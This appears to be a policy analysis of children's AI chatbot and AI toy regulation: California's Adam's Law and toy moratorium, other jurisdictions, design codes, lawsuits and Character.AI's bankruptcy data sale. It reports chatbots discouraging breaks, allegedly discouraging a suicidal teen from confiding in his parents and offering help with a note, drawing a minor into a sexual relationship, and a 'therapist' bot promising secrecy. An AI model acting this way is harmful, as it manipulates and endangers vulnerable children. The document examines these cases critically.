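From 1 July 2027, *SB 1119* (full text in GovBuddy, 2026) requires an operator that admits children to limit them by default to one hour per session and two hours a day. The operator must also turn off notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default, with some flexibility on memory for those aged 16 and over. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so a teenager who unlinks her account would return to the strict defaults. The daily limit applies separately to each company's chatbots, so she could still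 spend two hours with ChatGPT and two more with Meta AI.

The law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to have feelings, expressing romantic interest, flattering a child excessively, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, or discouraging breaks. ChatGPT told one tester, "You don't have to stop talking to me", which looks like an example of discouraging breaks. But one such answer would not automatically break the law, because a company can take reasonable measures and its model can still sometimes produce such answers.

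The text is more flexible than Lecher's report, which says that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. If the danger is credible and imminent, the operator must alert a parent whose account is linked, offer the child a quick connection to a crisis line, or do both. The duty to notify does not apply where it would risk serious harm to the child. This exception could protect a girl with a violent father, but only if the company knows about him. If the operator learns that a child has seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations, it must tell a parent where practicable.

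A prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. One negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost $50 million. Families can sue over actual harm from failures in crisis response, default settings or the limits on what a chatbot says, but not over violations of the law's separate rules on data and advertising.

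Companies must undergo independent audits by 2029, but those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption spares small firms a large expense, but it also covers most companies that make companion apps. The full audit reports stay confidential, and parents will see only a summary.

The timing also appears to leave a gap. Adam's Law removes SB 243's special duties towards minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements start six months later. During those six months, California's chatbot statutes will not require the three-hour reminder or the measures against sexually explicit material for minors, though the general duty to have a suicide protocol continues.

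### A four-year halt on talking toys

Newsom signed SB 867 on the same day. Its one operative rule forbids anyone to make or sell a toy that includes a companion chatbot (GovBuddy, *SB 867*, 2026). The ban lasts until 1 January 2031 and covers products for children under 16 to play with. It doesn't stop families from keeping toys they already own.

Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, argued that toys had reached the market without proper safeguards. His office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk* cites tests in which toys discussed sexual subjects in depth. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, objected in *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* that a ban only postpones the problem, since lawmakers will still need rules for these toys when it ends. It also feared that an earlier version, which covered products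 for anyone under 18, would cover tutoring tools built around play. Lawmakers lowered the age to 16, still above the limit of 14 in the main American toy standard.

A pause would be much more useful if somebody used it to run the trials that toy makers have not run, but the law doesn't require or fund any. The ban also depends on a definition written for chatbots. A toy that keeps no memory of past conversations might not "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", and Miko 3 could barely retain the previous question when PIRG tested it. A maker could perhaps escape the ban by removing a toy's memory, which would reduce one risk and leave the others. Voice assistants in stand-alone speakers are exempt if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to draw an emotional response. It is debatable whether an Echo that makes up bedtime stories with a child meets that test.

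### Other states and Washington

Since November 2025, New York has required operators of AI companions to detect talk of suicide and remind users that they aren't talking to a person. It has also enacted a temporary ban on AI toys. Colorado's 2026 law requires age estimation for any conversational AI service open to the public, according to Eichen and Leong. The Genius of Play's *AI Companion Chatbot Legislation Update* (2026), from the toy industry, reports that a growing number of states have companion-chatbot laws. Companies complain about having to follow many different rules, though they may apply the strictest state's rules everywhere to avoid building several versions.

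The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. He also asked officials to propose national legislation that would exempt state child-safety laws, but the order did not clearly protect those laws from the task force. By June 2026 the efforts to block state laws were faltering, MLex reported. The federal government will probably find it hardest to justify blocking laws on children's chatbots, since both Republican and Democratic states have passed them.

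### The European Union, Britain and China

The EU's AI Act bans AI that exploits a person's vulnerability due to age in ways likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026, it has also required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious, and it may not be obvious to a young child. Under EU data-protection law, a company that relies on consent to process a child's data needs a parent's consent if the child is under 16. Countries can lower that age to as low as 13. A new toy-safety regulation, which applies from August 2030, will require manufacturers to consider risks to children's mental health as well as physical dangers.

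In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires services to protect children from harmful content, but Parliament wrote it with social media and search engines in mind. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, says it covers chatbots that search the web or let users share what they generate with each other. A chatbot that only talks to one person at a time may not be covered, and ministers promised in February 2026 to close that gap. British data-protection law applies whether or not the Act covers a chatbot.

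China treats personal information about children under 14 as sensitive and requires a guardian's consent to use it. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI that imitates a human companion. They went further than California on parental control by requiring a guardian's consent before a minor could use such a service for emotional companionship. They also provided for a minors' mode with time limits, alerts to guardians, and a person to take over the conversation when a user spoke of suicide. Like OpenAI's age prediction, these measures would require companies to monitor conversations closely, and companies in China can less easily refuse to share the results with the state.

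### Design codes

Britain's Children's Code is an influential set of design rules for children's products. The Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data-protection regulator, issued it under a 2018 statute, and courts must take it into account. It applies to online services that under-18s are likely to use, even if the company built them for adults, and it explicitly covers connected toys. Privacy settings must be high by default, and companies may not use design tricks to persuade children to give up data. If parents can monitor a child, the child must see an obvious sign when they are doing so. A toy should also show when it is recording, for example with a light.

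The code concerns data, so it is of little use for judging a chatbot's answer about matches or a toy that calls itself a best friend. In its broader guidance on AI and children, UNICEF asks governments and companies to protect children's safety, privacy and wellbeing, treat them fairly, and explain how AI affects them. The Children and AI Design Code from 5Rights, a British children's charity, is more practical. The charity asks developers to identify and reduce risks to children at each stage of a product's life, from its purpose and data to testing, release, monitoring and withdrawal. Both documents are voluntary, so a toy maker faces no penalty for ignoring them.

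The table compares the codes with the American laws. Most of the duties listed under Adam's Law start in July 2027.

| Safeguard | COPPA | SB 243 | Adam's Law | Children's Code | UNICEF and 5Rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Establishing age | Omits | Omits | Requires, unless all users get children's protections | Requires, with the same exception | Recommend designing for the child's age |
| Limits on children's data | Requires, with a parent's consent under 13 | Omits | Requires | Requires | Recommend |
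| Risk assessment before release | Omits | Omits | Requires | Requires for risks from data | Recommend |
| Referral to a crisis service | Omits | Requires | Requires | Omits | General advice on safety |
| Alert to a parent | Omits | Omits | Requires this or a direct link to a crisis line | Omits | General advice on safety |
| No claims of feelings or romance | Omits | Omits | Requires reasonable measures | Omits | General advice on wellbeing |
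| Limits on time | Omits | Requires a reminder every three hours | Requires by default | Recommends easy ways to pause | General advice on wellbeing |
| Independent audit | Omits | Omits | Requires from larger companies by 2029 | Omits | General advice on accountability |

None of these sources requires a company to show that its product helps children learn, or that it doesn't reduce the time they spend talking with their parents. A toy could therefore meet every requirement in the table and still displace those conversations, as critics fear.

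### Two families in court

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI that October, as well as its founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology. She alleged that a chatbot playing a character from *Game of Thrones* had drawn her son into an emotional and sexual relationship and failed to get him help when he spoke of suicide. She also claimed that the company used addictive design features, according to *SB 867* (2026), a fact sheet from the campaign group Children Now.

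Character.AI argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's output. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the case continue. Google said it had not designed or managed the app. In January 2026 the companies settled with Garcia and several other families. No jury heard the evidence, so the case did not resolve whether the chatbot caused Sewell's death or whether the law treats a chatbot's words as speech.

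Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide in California. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them, gave him information about methods and offered to help write a note. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had broken the terms of use. The last point is a weak answer to parents, because a safeguard has to protect a suicidal teenager whatever terms he accepted.

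Adam's Law is named after the family's son, and its supporters often treat the family's account of his death as established. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, refers to his death "after coaching by ChatGPT". But legislators don't try cases, so their vote for the law doesn't settle what happened.

Complaints like these are most useful for the conversations they quote. If a chat log is genuine, it shows that a product on sale to the public produced those words in a conversation with a real child, which a tester posing as a teenager can't show. It doesn't show what the child would have done without the chatbot, and the family's lawyers choose which passages to quote. A few lawsuits among many millions of users also can't show how common such conversations are. A settlement adds little evidence, since a company may settle because it expects to lose or to avoid a trial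 that would be expensive and painful even if it won.

Lawsuits can still lead companies to change their products. In late 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, according to Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. This was much stricter than any law then required.

### Minors' chats in a bankruptcy sale

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction, including users' conversations. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the data came from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It included location-related data and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. These scores were created as a safeguard, but they were some of the most sensitive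 information in the sale because they could show a buyer which teenagers had seemed to be in danger.

The opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed one day before Character.AI selected it. The company tried to keep its backer secret, but the judge made disclosure a condition. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, identifies the backer as the New York investment firm Octave Advisors. Under the first terms, the buyer would have paid $10 million and would not have had to keep Character.AI's privacy promises after the sale closed.

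Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. They argued that state law forbids selling users' personal information, especially chats that people wrote as minors, and asked the court to at least exclude children's conversations. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) calls for the court to pause the sale of the models too, because the company may have trained them on data it had no right to use. Jones also recalls a test in which a Character.AI "therapist" promised that anything the user shared "stays just between you and me".

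In 2000 the FTC sued to stop Toysmart, a bankrupt online toy shop, from selling customer data that included children's names and birth dates. Disney was Toysmart's majority owner, and a Disney subsidiary eventually paid $50,000 to have the data destroyed. Congress later required courts to hear from a privacy ombudsman before approving certain sales that would break a company's privacy policy.

On 2 December, Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million. Disney won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the new owner will receive users' data, except the accounts and data of under-18s. This exception meets much of the states' main demand, but it may not protect a 13-year-old who registered as an adult,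 or a 19-year-old whose most private chats date from when she was 15.

The sale of Character.AI still needed the court's approval, and *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) gives 7 and 8 December as the hearing dates. Adam's Law will forbid operators to sell a child's personal information gathered through a companion chatbot, but not until July 2027. COPPA protects children under 13, so it did not cover most of the teenagers who confided in Character.AI's chatbots.
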